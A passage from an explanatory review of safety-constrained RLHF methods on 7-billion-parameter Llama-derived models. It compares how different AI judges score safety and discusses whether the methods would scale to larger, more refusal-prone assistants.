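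When Peng and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated about nine in ten responses safe, while GPT-4 rated only about half safe. This suggests that the measured safety rate can depend heavily on the judge. Part of the difference could be that the two judges use different thresholds for what counts as safe.

Huang and colleagues' GPT-4-turbo comparisons are more independent, since that judge had no part in the training. But a win rate over the reference model shows only the direction of a change and can't confirm that safety rose by a particular margin. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare their one-shot and iterated models directly. It tended to rate the iterated models higher on both helpfulness and safety at most margins. On 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of adversarial prompts, it gave the iterated models higher safety scores at every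 margin.

The one-shot model with a target of 7 gained 6.5 points of safety on average, but it still gave detailed help with money laundering and cyberbullying in sample responses that Zhang and colleagues print. The iterated model declined both requests. The researchers chose these samples, so the examples do not show how often such answers occur.

### Larger and newer models

All the models trained in these experiments have seven billion parameters and derive from the 2023 Llama family. Huang and colleagues lacked the resources for larger ones but expect their method to scale without difficulty. Zhang and colleagues list large models and more complex constraints among the cases that still need testing. Kim and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on the same dataset, but they used SafeDPO, which has no multiplier to predict.

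The reference model's size may matter less than its behavior. Alpaca often gives both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, so 128 samples usually contain enough of each to estimate the effect of a multiplier. A modern assistant that already refuses nearly every dangerous request leaves much less variation to reweight, so the attainable margin would be smaller. A sample of ordinary size could also miss the rare harmful answers that the safety requirement is meant to prevent.
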